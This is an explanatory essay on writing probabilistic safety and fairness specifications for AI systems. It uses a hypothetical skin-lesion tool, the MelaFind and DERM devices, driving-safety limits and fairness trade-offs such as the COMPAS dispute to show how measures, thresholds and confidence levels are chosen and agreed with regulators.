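# Turning Safety and Fairness Requirements into Probabilistic Specifications Agreed with Regulators

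## What it takes to make a safety requirement checkable

A probabilistic specification is a requirement that states how often a system may fail, under which conditions, and how much confidence the evidence must provide. Engineers write such requirements for machines whose failures nobody can rule out. For civil aircraft, the usual limit on catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours. Laws and policies on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly use ordinary words, requiring a system to be safe, fair or accurate enough. Before anyone can check compliance, someone has to turn those words into a statement that evidence can confirm or refute.

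A hypothetical skin-lesion tool takes a family doctor's photograph of a suspicious mole and recommends for or against sending the patient to a dermatologist. In the European Union it would probably count as a high-risk system, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) expect of melanoma detectors generally in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* The EU's AI Act would then require the developer to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the full text of Article 15 contains no number (European Commission, *Article 15*). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duty applies from 2 August 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*).

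Suppose two honest testers try the tool on the same 2,000 patients, of whom 100 have melanoma. The tool wrongly clears 10 of the patients with melanoma and wrongly refers 90 of those with harmless lesions. One tester correctly calculates that the tool was right for 1,900 of the 2,000 patients, or 95%, and passes it. The other looks only at the patients with melanoma, correctly calculates that the tool missed 10% of them, and fails it.

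*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that accuracy in the Act means a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, not its share of correct answers. That gives testers a reason to look beyond the 95%, but it does not settle how many missed melanomas are too many. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court ruling that would settle it, and they expect the coming European standards to deal mostly with procedure. Compliance aids also leave the threshold open. The checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes the question of what the threshold for appropriate accuracy is, but the developer has to supply the answer.

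Older rules have this problem too. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Rule 163 of the British Highway Code, which tells a driver who has overtaken to move back to the left as soon as possible but not to cut in. A driving instructor can explain this with examples, but a test engineer needs a distance or a time. More generally, the paper argues that every technique for showing that a system is trustworthy, whether mathematical proof, monitoring in use or testing, needs a specification before it can start.

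### The four parts of a specification

A *property* is what people want of a system in ordinary words, such as "accurate enough". A *specification* restates the property so that evidence can show whether the system has it. For the lesion tool, one possible specification is this:

*Among adults whose family doctor photographs a suspicious lesion, the tool fails to refer at most 5% of melanomas, and the evidence must show this at 95% confidence.*

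The sentence has four parts. The *measure* is the quantity that stands for the property, here the share of melanomas not referred. It includes a *unit of exposure*, which is the unit in the denominator of the failure rate. The *operating domain* is the set of users, inputs and conditions for which the claim holds. The *threshold* is the highest failure rate the specification allows. The *confidence level* limits how often the checking procedure may pass a system whose true failure rate exceeds the threshold.

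MelaFind, a real device, illustrates the same parts. It was a hand-held imager with software that classified pigmented skin lesions, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in November 2011. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2011) records the main aim of its trial. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives a contrasting example, a sample requirement for a self-driving vehicle.

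| Part | Lesion tool (hypothetical) | MelaFind trial | Sample driving requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure, with unit of exposure | melanomas not referred, per melanoma | melanomas detected, per melanoma the device could read | accidents, per hour of operation |
| Operating domain | adults whose family doctor photographs a suspicious lesion | lesions rated "melanoma cannot be ruled out" or "not melanoma" by a dermatologist | daylight, major highways |
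| Threshold | at most 5% | at least 95% | less than one per million hours |
| Confidence level | 95% | 95% | none |

The unit of exposure is easy to overlook, but it can greatly change how large a failure rate looks. If one photographed patient in twenty has melanoma, a tool that misses 5% of melanomas fails one patient in 400. Its failure rate is therefore 5% per melanoma but 0.25% per photographed patient. Both rates are correct, and a vendor would presumably advertise the lower one.

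The measure also has to cover cases in which the system gives no answer. MelaFind could not read 162 of the 1,831 lesions in its trial, and 27 of those were melanomas. The device caught 125 of the 127 melanomas it could read, or 98%. Counting all 27 unreadable melanomas as misses would lower that figure to 81%. This would be harsh, because under the approved instructions dermatologists were supposed to re-examine unreadable lesions with a biopsy in mind. But a specification has to define whether unreadable cases count as misses.

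Car engineers call the operating domain the "operational design domain", which Leahy and colleagues would like to extend to other autonomous systems. MelaFind's operating domain was narrow. It covered lesions between 2 and 22 millimetres across on unbroken skin, excluding those on the palms or soles or under the nails. Dermatologists had already picked every lesion in the trial for biopsy. Only nine of the 1,831 came from patients with the two darkest of the six standard skin types, so the trial provides almost no evidence about such patients. The lesion tool's pictures would come from family doctors rather than specialists, so its developer could not assume it would match MelaFind's 98%.

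A specification also usually needs more than one sentence. A tool that referred every patient would miss no melanomas and so would meet the lesion tool's specification. MelaFind's trial therefore had a second aim, which was for the device to clear more of the harmless lesions than the trial's dermatologists did. The device met this aim by clearing 10.6% of them, compared with the dermatologists' 5.5%, but about nine in ten harmless lesions still got a positive result.

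### A failure rate and confidence in it

A tool's failure rate is the share of melanomas it would miss across all the patients in its operating domain. Nobody observes this rate directly. If the tool misses four of 100 melanomas in a test, the estimated rate is 4%, but that result depends partly on chance. A tool with a true failure rate of 7% would miss four or fewer about one time in six.

The confidence level limits the chance of that kind of luck. At 95% confidence, the tester must choose a pass mark that a tool worse than the threshold would reach at most one time in twenty. The 95% describes the checking procedure, not how often the tool gives the right answer or how likely a tool that has passed is to be good. MelaFind's aim used 95% twice, once for sensitivity (the share of melanomas detected) and once for confidence, and the two figures are unrelated.

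Whether a device meets a requirement can depend on the details of the calculation, as MelaFind's result shows. In the group of lesions named in the main aim, the device detected 112 of 114 melanomas. The company computed a one-sided lower bound, which puts the whole 5% allowance for bad luck at the lower end, and got 95.10%, just above the threshold. The FDA also computed a two-sided 95% interval, which splits the allowance between both ends and so sets a stricter lower bound. That interval began at 94.1%, so the device met its aim only under the one-sided calculation.

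Even with a one-sided test, whether the device passed depended on the formula. By ordinary binomial arithmetic, a device that missed exactly 5% of melanomas would miss two or fewer out of 114 about 7% of the time, which is above the 5% limit. The company used a variant, the mid-P method, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed and gives 4.6%. Statisticians use both methods, and both are legitimate, so "95% confidence" did not fully specify the test. The FDA accepted the one-sided reading and treated the aim as met.

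### Proofs, tests and the right question

*Verification* means showing that a system meets its specification. Leahy and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Engineers can prove by logic that some systems meet the requirement. Such proofs aren't feasible for most complex systems, so engineers either prove properties of a simplified mathematical model or run tests, in simulation or in the real world.

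A proof about a model is exact, but its result may be wrong for the real clinic if the model's assumptions are wrong. Suppose the lesion tool misses 4% of melanomas, and the model assumes that a nurse who reviews the cleared photographs catches half of those. The model then gives a miss rate of exactly 2%. If the tool and the nurse both miss the same pale, featureless melanomas, the true rate could be close to 4%, and checking the mathematics would not reveal the error. A test of the tool and nurse together on real patients doesn't need this assumption, because its results include the melanomas that both miss. However, it covers only the patients tested, and it leaves the statistical doubt described above.

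Testing becomes impractical for very rare failures. To gather enough accident data for the driving requirement in the table, a company would have to run unverified vehicles on public roads for a long time. Engineers of conventional systems avoid this by using the overall accident rate to work out how reliable each sensor, actuator and controller must be, and then checking each component. Leahy and colleagues think this approach will have to change for systems that interpret scenes and plan their own actions.

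A specification also needs *validation*, which means showing that it captures what people cared about. A system can pass verification without settling this question, and MelaFind nearly did. The device had met its main aims when the FDA's outside advisers reviewed it in November 2010. They voted 10 to 6 that there was reasonable assurance of its safety, 8 to 6 that there was reasonable assurance of its effectiveness, and only 8 to 7 that its benefits outweighed its risks. Their worries were mostly about matters outside the trial's aims: doctors who were not dermatologists might use the device, a negative reading might lead a doctor to skip a biopsy that the patient needed, and some melanomas were unreadable. The FDA kept the threshold but changed the conditions of use. Only dermatologists who had completed a training programme could use MelaFind, and the label had to report how the device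 did on unreadable lesions.

### Who sets the number, and when

How much failure is acceptable is a value judgement. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that researchers in the PROVE-AI study fixed an algorithm's cut-off in advance, aiming to catch 95% of melanomas. The algorithm caught 92 of 95 (96.8%) and wrongly flagged more than 300 other lesions, roughly six in ten of them. Someone has to decide whether finding 92 cancers justifies worrying those patients and perhaps performing some unnecessary biopsies. More data would make both rates more precise but would not settle that question. The case for leaving the decision to a body with public authority is that the developer has a financial interest in it, while the patients who will live with the errors have no part in making it. Public bodies do not always make the decision, however. When the FDA (2022) proposed lighter regulation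 for skin lesion analysers, it referred to tests with "acceptable performance thresholds" but did not specify any thresholds.

Whether a tool meets a given number is a technical question, and two competent testers with the same data and method should agree on the answer. Setting that number involves value judgements, and so does choosing the measure and the test data, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue. Choosing the confidence level does too, because a higher level protects patients from bad tools but makes it more likely that a good tool fails for lack of evidence. Public authority therefore has to stand behind the whole specification, not only its threshold, before the technical work begins.

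The specification also has to be complete before anyone sees the results. If the developer learns that the tool misses 7% of melanomas and then proposes 8% as the acceptable rate, the tool is certain to pass. The AI Act calls for thresholds to be defined in advance. The choice of analysis has to be fixed in advance too. If a developer can pick the most favorable of five independent analyses, each with a one-in-twenty chance of passing an inadequate tool, that tool has a 23% chance of passing, yet the final report would still state "95% confidence".

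MelaFind's maker and the FDA signed a binding agreement on the sensitivity and specificity endpoints before the study began, according to NS Medical Devices, a trade publication. The FDA at first found the device "not approvable". Medtech Insight's *Mela Sciences Cites Binding Study Protocol Pact As Key To FDA Reversal* reports that the company's chief executive later credited the agreement with helping to reverse that finding. He was not a neutral witness, but his explanation is plausible because neither a regulator nor a company can easily change a pass mark after signing an agreement on it.

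The first step is therefore to choose the measure, which is itself hard to do for fairness requirements. The next steps are to set the acceptable failure rate and then write the exact requirement, which engineers may put into a formal logic so that a computer can check it against a model. The developer and the regulator agree on all three before the decisive testing starts. Several of these steps are harder for self-driving vehicles and for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. For general-purpose models, this is because developers do not fix the tasks in advance.

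However, the two sides need to understand the methods of checking before they agree, because the agreement has to name the methods and some combinations of figures are impossible to satisfy. By the exact calculation, a test on fewer than 59 melanomas cannot show a miss rate of at most 5% at 95% confidence, even if the tool catches every one. No tool could pass under an agreement that set those figures but provided for only 40 melanomas. MelaFind's protocol required at least 93, the smallest number at which a device can miss one melanoma and still pass.

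## Choosing what to measure

It is safer to start with the harms that people could suffer, work back to the events that cause them, and only then choose a quantity to measure. A developer who already has labelled photographs will be tempted to measure whatever the labels allow.

### From a harm to an event someone can count

For the lesion tool, the most serious harm is a melanoma that doctors treat late because the tool cleared it. Flagging a harmless mole can also harm the patient, by causing worry and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy. Other harms fall on people who never use the tool. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on which technologies to use, describes these in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). It discusses a real product, DERM, which sorts lesions after a family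 doctor has made an urgent referral. Only 6% of urgent skin cancer referrals in the UK turn out to be cancer. Patients in the other 94% compete for dermatologists' time with patients who have painful conditions such as psoriasis, so a tool that refers too many people makes those with other conditions wait longer.

The developer then traces each harm to an observable event. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) describes how this works for cars. A fault makes the car behave dangerously, for example by failing to slow down. This becomes a hazardous event only if a pedestrian is nearby, and it causes harm only if nobody controls it. The probability of harm depends on how often the fault appears, how long the car operates where it could hurt someone, and how often someone can control the event.

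In the lesion tool's chain, the tool clears a photograph of a melanoma and nobody catches the mistake in time. The harm at the end may be a death, but deaths take years to appear and have many other causes. The developer can count cleared melanomas much sooner.

| Harm | Observable event | Unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| late treatment | the tool clears a melanoma | melanoma |
| worry, perhaps a biopsy | the tool refers a harmless lesion | harmless lesion |
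| longer waits for other patients | a referral takes an urgent appointment | 1,000 photographed patients |
| no answer for the patient | the tool cannot read the photograph | photographed lesion |

The right unit depends on who is asking. A patient with melanoma would want to know how often the tool misses one, while a patient whom the tool has cleared would want to know how often such results are wrong. Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, publishes both figures in *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK*. The company reports that DERM caught 97% of 1,889 melanomas, which implies about 57 misses. It also reports a negative predictive value (the share of cleared lesions that really were free of the disease) of 99.9% for melanoma, based on 89,790 cases. The same 57 or so misses are 3% of the melanomas but only about 0.06% of the cleared lesions.

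A health service also needs to know how many people's cancers a tool would miss. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports over 650,000 urgent skin cancer referrals for 2023/24. If 6% of those patients had cancer and a tool that missed 3% of cancers assessed them all, it would miss nearly 1,200 people with cancer a year.

The next task is to write down the operating domain. For the lesion tool, it might cover photographs of adults, each showing one lesion and taken by a doctor or nurse through a specified magnifying lens. It might exclude lesions under hair or on the palms, soles, nails or mucous membranes, as DERM's does. A doctor can check all these conditions before taking the picture. "Photographs of adequate quality" would be a worse condition, because the developer could decide after a miss that the photograph had been inadequate.

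### Four choices behind "accurate"

The share of correct answers is the most obvious measure of accuracy, but it can be high even when a detector misses every case. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show this with a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Suppose that 20 people in a general population of 10,000 have melanoma. A detector that always answers "no" is right about the other 9,980, so it is 99.8% accurate but finds no melanomas. In the lesion tool's test, always answering "no" would be right 95% of the time, the same score as the tool, which found 90 of the 100 melanomas.

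The app's figure was probably a negative predictive value, not accuracy in this sense. Medical Brief's *First AI skin cancer detector approved in Europe* (2025) reported that DERM had "99.8% accuracy in ruling out cancer". Clinical Trials Arena's *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics DERM AI melanoma tool* gives the same number as a negative predictive value, from a report on more than 33,500 patients, and gives 98.9% for face-to-face dermatologists. Always answering "no" would also give a negative predictive value of 99.8% in the general population above, but only 94% among urgent referrals, where 6% have skin cancer. DERM's figure is much more impressive than the always-"no" example suggests, but only for patients whom a doctor has already found worrying. The comparison with dermatologists is fair only if cancer was equally common among the patients they saw.

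Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices in any evaluation of accuracy, and they find a value judgement in each.

The first choice is which measure to use. Plain accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a needless referral as equally bad, which few patients would accept. Recall, also called sensitivity, accounts only for missed melanomas. Precision is the share of referred patients who really have melanoma, so it ignores the missed ones. A developer could instead weight one type of error by its importance, but this assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists reject. In *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns that overall accuracy is "not a particularly useful measure" and usually needs breaking down.

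A developer who uses several measures has to choose how to balance them. The F1 score combines recall and precision into one number, their harmonic mean. A tool that finds 90 of 100 melanomas, with about half of its referrals correct, scores 0.64, and so does a tool that finds only 50 of the 100, with about nine in ten referrals correct. The second tool misses five times as many cancers, but the F1 score alone does not show this. Reporting recall and precision separately does, although the developer must then decide how strict to be about each. The AI Act requires developers to list and justify their measures and to report accuracy for relevant groups of people, but it does not explicitly require them to report the components of a combined measure separately.

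The third choice concerns the test data. A result applies only to the kinds of patient in the test set, and few test sets are large enough to cover everyone. Suppose the lesion tool's developer wants a separate result for every combination of sex, three age bands and three skin tones. That makes 18 groups, and the test's 100 melanomas would average fewer than six per group. A 5% limit requires at least 59 melanomas per group, so the study would need more than 1,000 melanomas and, at one melanoma per twenty patients, over 21,000 patients. This assumes melanoma is equally common in every group. Stakeholders told NICE that less than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. A study that didn't select patients by ethnicity would need more than 11,800 skin cancers to include 59 from those groups. The developer therefore has to decide which groups get a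 separate result.

The last choice is the threshold. A tool that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should presumably do better than dermatologists, while one that only supports family doctors might not need to. Even "as good as a human" doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average doctor or the best one.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that no prescribed measure or uniform threshold could work for every high-risk system. This is convincing because the Act covers areas as different as education and law enforcement. A regulator could still set a measure and threshold for melanoma detection in a stated setting. However, even a good measure does not determine which patients the errors affect. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* describes how a large number of distinct models can reach similar accuracy while making mistakes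 about different people. For example, two versions of the lesion tool could each miss five of the same 100 melanomas, with no patient missed by both.

### Where the right answers come from

A miss rate also depends on the ground truth, which is the set of diagnoses that testers treat as correct. A biopsy can usually provide the correct diagnosis for a lesion that the tool refers. It is harder to get one for a lesion that the tool clears, because doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that looks harmless.

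Missing diagnoses among cleared patients can make a tool's miss rate look much lower than it is. Suppose a tool with a 5% limit on missed melanomas assesses 100 patients who have melanoma, refers 90 and clears 10. Doctors confirm all 90, but only four of the 10 cleared patients return and get a diagnosis before the study ends. The recorded miss rate is then four out of 94, or 4.3%, so the tool appears to meet its limit even though its true miss rate is 10%.

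DERM's evidence had related gaps. The company gave NICE data on 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 came from a recent version of the software and had final outcomes that could be used to calculate sensitivity. In one study, a single dermatologist's opinion was the ground truth for every lesion without a biopsy, which worried NICE's committee. The lesion tool's specification could require a biopsy result where one exists. For other lesions, it could require the agreed opinion of three dermatologists who have not seen the tool's answer, plus a year of follow-up for every cleared patient.

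Some tasks, such as scoring bids for government contracts, have no right answers to check against. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which a language model, GPT-4o, replaced one of two human scorers. The researchers measured how often the two scorers disagreed. On 200 made-up bids, pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and human–AI pairs 2.8%. If those are percentages of bids, the difference is less than half a bid. But two reviewers with the same prejudice will agree with each other, so a low rate of disagreement is evidence of consistency but little evidence that the best bid won. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a similar case in radiology, where an AI system is sometimes required only to match what an expert says.

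### Dividing the limit

Engineers can divide a system-wide limit among conditions as well as components. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends provisionally reserving a fraction of the total acceptable risk for each hazard.

To divide a limit among conditions, the developer multiplies the miss rate in each condition by that condition's share of the exposure, then adds the results. These are hypothetical figures for the lesion tool, whose limit is 5%:

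| Condition | Share of melanomas | Miss rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| dark lesion, sharp photograph | 70% | 3% | 2.1% |
| dark lesion, blurred photograph | 20% | 7% | 1.4% |
| pale lesion | 10% | 12% | 1.2% |
| all | 100% | | 4.7% |

The shares have to be shares of melanomas because the limit is per melanoma. Using shares of photographs would give the wrong total if pale and dark lesions were not equally likely to be cancerous.

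The tool stays within its limit with this mix of patients. In a clinic where the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, the same tool would miss 6.0% of melanomas and exceed the limit. The developer therefore needs to state the assumed shares in the specification and check them after deployment. A patient with a pale melanoma also faces a 12% risk that the tool misses it, whatever the average is, so a separate limit for each condition may be necessary.

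Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, do a similar calculation for self-driving cars and pedestrians. They allow a collision at 30 to 40 km/h once per 100 million hours. They assume that a car travelling at 50 km/h meets a pedestrian in the road once per 1,000 hours on urban roads, but only once per million hours on highways. Dividing the permitted collision rate by the encounter rate gives the highest permitted probability of such a collision per encounter, which is one in 100,000 on urban roads and one in 100 on highways. The highway limit is less strict because encounters there are rarer.

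The exposure figure is the weak point, because it may change once the system is in use. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) discusses a case study that estimated exposure from experienced human drivers on a set route, and objects that exposure cannot be independent of the automated system. A car that brakes earlier or keeps further from the kerb than those drivers will meet different situations. The lesion tool has the same problem, since doctors who can get a quick answer may start photographing moles they would once have ignored.

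How to divide a limit among components depends on how their failures combine. If any one failure is enough to miss a melanoma, the developer can set limits for each component that add up to the overall limit. For example, a 5% limit might be split into 1% for photographs that leave out the lesion, 3.5% for the tool and 0.5% for lost referral letters. The total cannot exceed 5% even if the failures share a cause, because a melanoma missed for two reasons counts only once. Krook and colleagues also allow each component a rate of failures and keep the sum within the system's limit.

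Backup checks are different, because harm occurs only if both checks fail. As with the nurse who reviews cleared photographs, it can be wrong to assume that the two fail independently. In one study, dermatologists working from photographs caught 97% of cancers. If DERM caught 95%, and such a dermatologist independently reviewed every lesion it cleared, the two together would miss 3% of 5%, or 0.15%. But the group that assessed the evidence for NICE estimated that adding a review would raise sensitivity from 95% to around 98%, which leaves about 2% missed, or 13 times as many. The exact ratio means little because the figures come from different sources, but a gap is to be expected, because some cancers are hard for both to find and a reviewer who knows that the software cleared a lesion may look less carefully. The specification should therefore set a limit on joint failures.

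### How a measure goes wrong

A measure can stop tracking the harm without anyone intending it. Suppose the lesion tool misses 7% of invasive melanomas, which have grown deeper into the skin, and 2% of the thin ones that have not. If 60% of melanomas are invasive, the overall miss rate is 5.0%. If doctors then start to photograph moles earlier and the invasive share falls to 30%, the miss rate drops to 3.5%, even though the tool is just as likely to miss an invasive melanoma as before. A separate limit for invasive melanomas would prevent this, and Skin Analytics publishes a separate target of 95% for them. The developer should also compare the miss rate with a result closer to the harm, such as how advanced melanomas are when doctors find them.

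Another problem is an operating domain that leaves out the hard cases. Narrowing the domain can be a good way to reduce risk. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* finds that, of three ways to deal with a hazard, changing the product's definition usually has the most effect. But when a medical tool excludes patients, they still need care. Studies of DERM excluded between 15.6% and 27.4% of lesions because of features such as hair or location. NICE notes that people from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely to have lesions on their palms and soles, which the software cannot assess, so the exclusion affects them more. The specification should state what share of each group it excludes and who will examine those patients. It should also require a result for the whole service, including the patients the tool excluded.

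Developers can also improve a measure while worsening what it was meant to represent. In one study, DERM caught 96.0% of cancers and dermatologists who saw the patients in person caught 93.8%. DERM looks better on that measure alone, but it cleared only 45.0% of the lesions that were not cancer and would have referred the rest, while the dermatologists cleared 77.4%. A second limit, on needless referrals, guards against developers catching more cancers simply by referring more lesions.

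A system can meet that limit while getting the right answers for the wrong reasons. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite AI systems that scored well at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays by exploiting irrelevant details in the images. If clinics put a ruler beside suspicious moles, the lesion tool might similarly learn to recognise the ruler. Testing it on photographs from clinics that supplied no training data would help expose this, provided those clinics do not use rulers in the same way.

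Finally, a score may have no unit. To illustrate statistical reasoning, Lee and colleagues imagine an AI system whose estimated risk score of 0.18 is acceptable because it is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. They do not say what either number measures. The score could mean 0.18 harmful errors per day, an 18% chance of at least one serious failure in a year, or a weighted average of several ratings, and these would call for very different decisions.

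Even if 0.18 is a failure rate, the comparison is incomplete without the amount of testing. Nine failures in 50 trials give 0.18, but a system with a true rate of 0.25 would have nine or fewer failures about 16% of the time. With 90 failures in 500 trials, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. The example is only a sketch, and elsewhere the paper asks for defined measures and confidence levels. The 5% tolerance in the contract-scoring pilot is ambiguous in a subtler way. The paper compares it in one place with the human–AI pairs' own inconsistency of 2.8%, but defines marginal risk as the difference from the human pairs, which was −0.2%. Both figures are below 5%, but a tolerance of five percentage points on the difference would let inconsistency rise from 3% to 8%. Writing every score as a count of stated events per stated unit removes this ambiguity. If a score combines several measures,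 each measure needs its own unit and limit.

### Properties that resist a number

Dignity and public trust are much harder to treat this way. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe public trust as a mixture of media, emotions, politics and competing interests, and they think much of the value of discussing such matters comes from people's differences. A single number would hide those differences. A system can also be safe without being trusted. A self-driving car in a crowded market square is safest if it waits until the way is completely clear, but people may not accept a car that never moves.

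A number can misrepresent patients' trust in the lesion tool. NICE's committee worried that patients cleared by software alone might not believe the result and would go back to their family doctor. The developer could therefore count the share of cleared patients who return within three months. But a clinic could lower this figure by making appointments harder to get, and some patients who return will have a melanoma that the tool missed. A low rate could mean that patients trust the tool or that they have given up trying to get an appointment.

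The usual reply is that people apply a measure even when they refuse to state one. Suppose one setting of the lesion tool misses five of 100 melanomas and needlessly refers 600 patients, and another misses three and needlessly refers 900. A developer who chooses the first has decided that finding one more melanoma is not worth 150 needless referrals, whether or not anybody wrote this down. Similarly, *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety, sorts hazards into integrity levels without stating how much risk the levels accept. Engineers who build cars to those levels therefore apply a limit that the public cannot see or dispute.

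This reply is convincing when the system has to make a trade-off anyway, as it does between misses and needless referrals. It is weaker for dignity, because there may be no rate of humiliation that a clinic is implicitly accepting. A duty can work better than a rate in such cases. Leahy and colleagues call for methods of translating ethical and social requirements into requirements on what a system does that testers can check. For the lesion tool, one duty would be to ask every patient for consent and offer a human examination as an alternative. An inspector can check whether clinics do this, though it covers only part of dignity. Broad standards such as "careful and competent" driving probably need both rates and duties. The specification should name the people who will judge whatever the rates and duties don't cover, or the developer will end up judging it by default.

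## Choosing a measure of fairness

Fairness between groups is easier to measure than dignity, because a tester can compare how a system treats each group. But there are several comparisons to choose from, and a system can pass one and fail another. In the table, A and B are two groups of patients, such as people with lighter and darker skin, and P stands for probability.

| Definition | Formula | Complaint it answers |
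|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(referred, given A) = P(referred, given B) | "My group gets this outcome less often." |
| Equal error rates (equalised odds) | P(missed, given melanoma and A) = P(missed, given melanoma and B), and likewise for false alarms | "The tool makes more mistakes about people like me." |
| Equal predictive value | P(melanoma, given referred and A) = P(melanoma, given referred and B) | "The same answer means something different for my group." |
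| Individual fairness | P(same answer, given two similar patients) ≥ 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance | "Someone just like me got a different answer." |

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, ignores whether the decisions were right. That can be an advantage when the record of right answers is unreliable, as with performance ratings from prejudiced managers. It suits the lesion tool badly because, if melanoma is four times as common in group A as in group B, a tool with equal referral rates must miss melanomas in A or refer many harmless moles in B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, accept that parity is sometimes the central goal, but consider it often neither feasible nor desirable in assessing risk.

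Equal error rates avoid this problem by comparing patients who have the same true diagnosis. A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only one kind of error, such as missed melanomas. Neither version guarantees a good tool. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, point out that a system that answers everyone at random satisfies equal opportunity. A developer could also close a gap by making the tool worse for the group it serves better. The specification therefore needs an absolute limit on the error rate for each group, which also limits the gap between groups. If the tool misses at most 5% of melanomas in every group, the miss rates of any two groups can't differ by more than five percentage points.

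Equal predictive value matters most to the person who reads the result. For tools that give a risk score, the corresponding condition is calibration within groups, which means that about 30% of the patients in each group who score 30% should have melanoma. Otherwise a doctor would have reason to treat two patients with the same score differently. Calibration doesn't always produce equal predictive value, although *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) treats the second as a consequence of the first. Suppose the tool refers everyone who scores above 30%, and the referred patients all score 90% in group A and 40% in group B. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, 90% of referrals are correct in group A and 40% in group B.

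Individual fairness depends on a definition of "similar". For the lesion tool, two photographs of the same mole in different light are clearly similar, and a tester can count how often the tool's answer changes between them. Two patients with different skin tones and different moles are harder to compare. Individual fairness also does little to reduce a gap between groups whose members differ in the features the tool uses.

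### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose the lesion tool finds 90% of melanomas in both groups, and half of its referrals in each group are correct. In group A, 200 of every 1,000 photographed patients have melanoma. The tool refers 180 of them and, because half its referrals are wrong, also refers 180 of the 800 patients with harmless lesions, a false-alarm rate of 22.5%. In group B, only 50 of every 1,000 photographed patients have melanoma. The tool refers 45 of them and 45 of the 950 with harmless lesions, a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. A patient with a harmless lesion is almost five times as likely to be referred in group A as in group B.

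The same reasoning works for any figures. Let *p* be the prevalence (the share of patients with melanoma), *d* the detection rate and *v* the predictive value of a referral. The tool correctly refers a share *p* × *d* of all patients. Each correct referral comes with (1 − *v*)/*v* false alarms. Dividing the false alarms by the share of patients without melanoma, 1 − *p*, gives an identity that Chouldechova published in a slightly different notation:

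false-alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *d*

If *v* and *d* are the same in both groups, the false-alarm rates differ whenever the prevalence, *p*, differs. The only exceptions are a tool that raises no false alarms and one that detects nothing. The developer can equalise the error rates instead. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% in both groups, 69% of referrals would be correct in group A but only 32% in group B.

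Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for risk scores. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to that group's prevalence, *p*. Let *x* be the average score of patients with melanoma and *y* the average score of patients without it, and require both to be the same in the two groups. Then *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p*, which rearranges to *y*/(1 − *x*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). The left side is the same for both groups, so if prevalence differs, the conditions can all hold only when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. They also show that a tool can come close to meeting all the conditions only if prevalence is nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This applies to human judges as well as software.

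Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants. Its defenders replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. In Chouldechova's analysis of the data, the false-alarm rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, while the tool failed to flag 28% of Black reoffenders and 48% of white reoffenders. Overall, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. These figures imply that about 62% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend, so both sides had described the tool more or less correctly.

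The identity does not show that the 51% and 39% are accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues define reoffending as a future arrest. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in measured prevalence comes from policing.

The choice between the definitions depends on what happens to people after the decision. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy in which a high-risk rating brings a longer penalty. If the rating added one year, then at the COMPAS false-alarm rates, Black defendants who never reoffend would receive penalties about 11 weeks longer on average than white defendants who never reoffend. That is a strong reason to equalise false-alarm rates, but her calculation would not apply if a high rating brought extra support instead. For the lesion tool, the gravest harm is a missed melanoma, so I expect a specification to prioritise equal detection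 rates and let predictive value vary with prevalence.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a numerical test to help enforce a legal ban on discrimination. Their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures compare selection rates, the share of each group's applicants whom an employer hires. If one group's rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard the gap as evidence of "adverse impact", a harmful effect on that group whatever the employer intended. An employer who hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants has a ratio of 0.70, which is below the threshold of 0.80.

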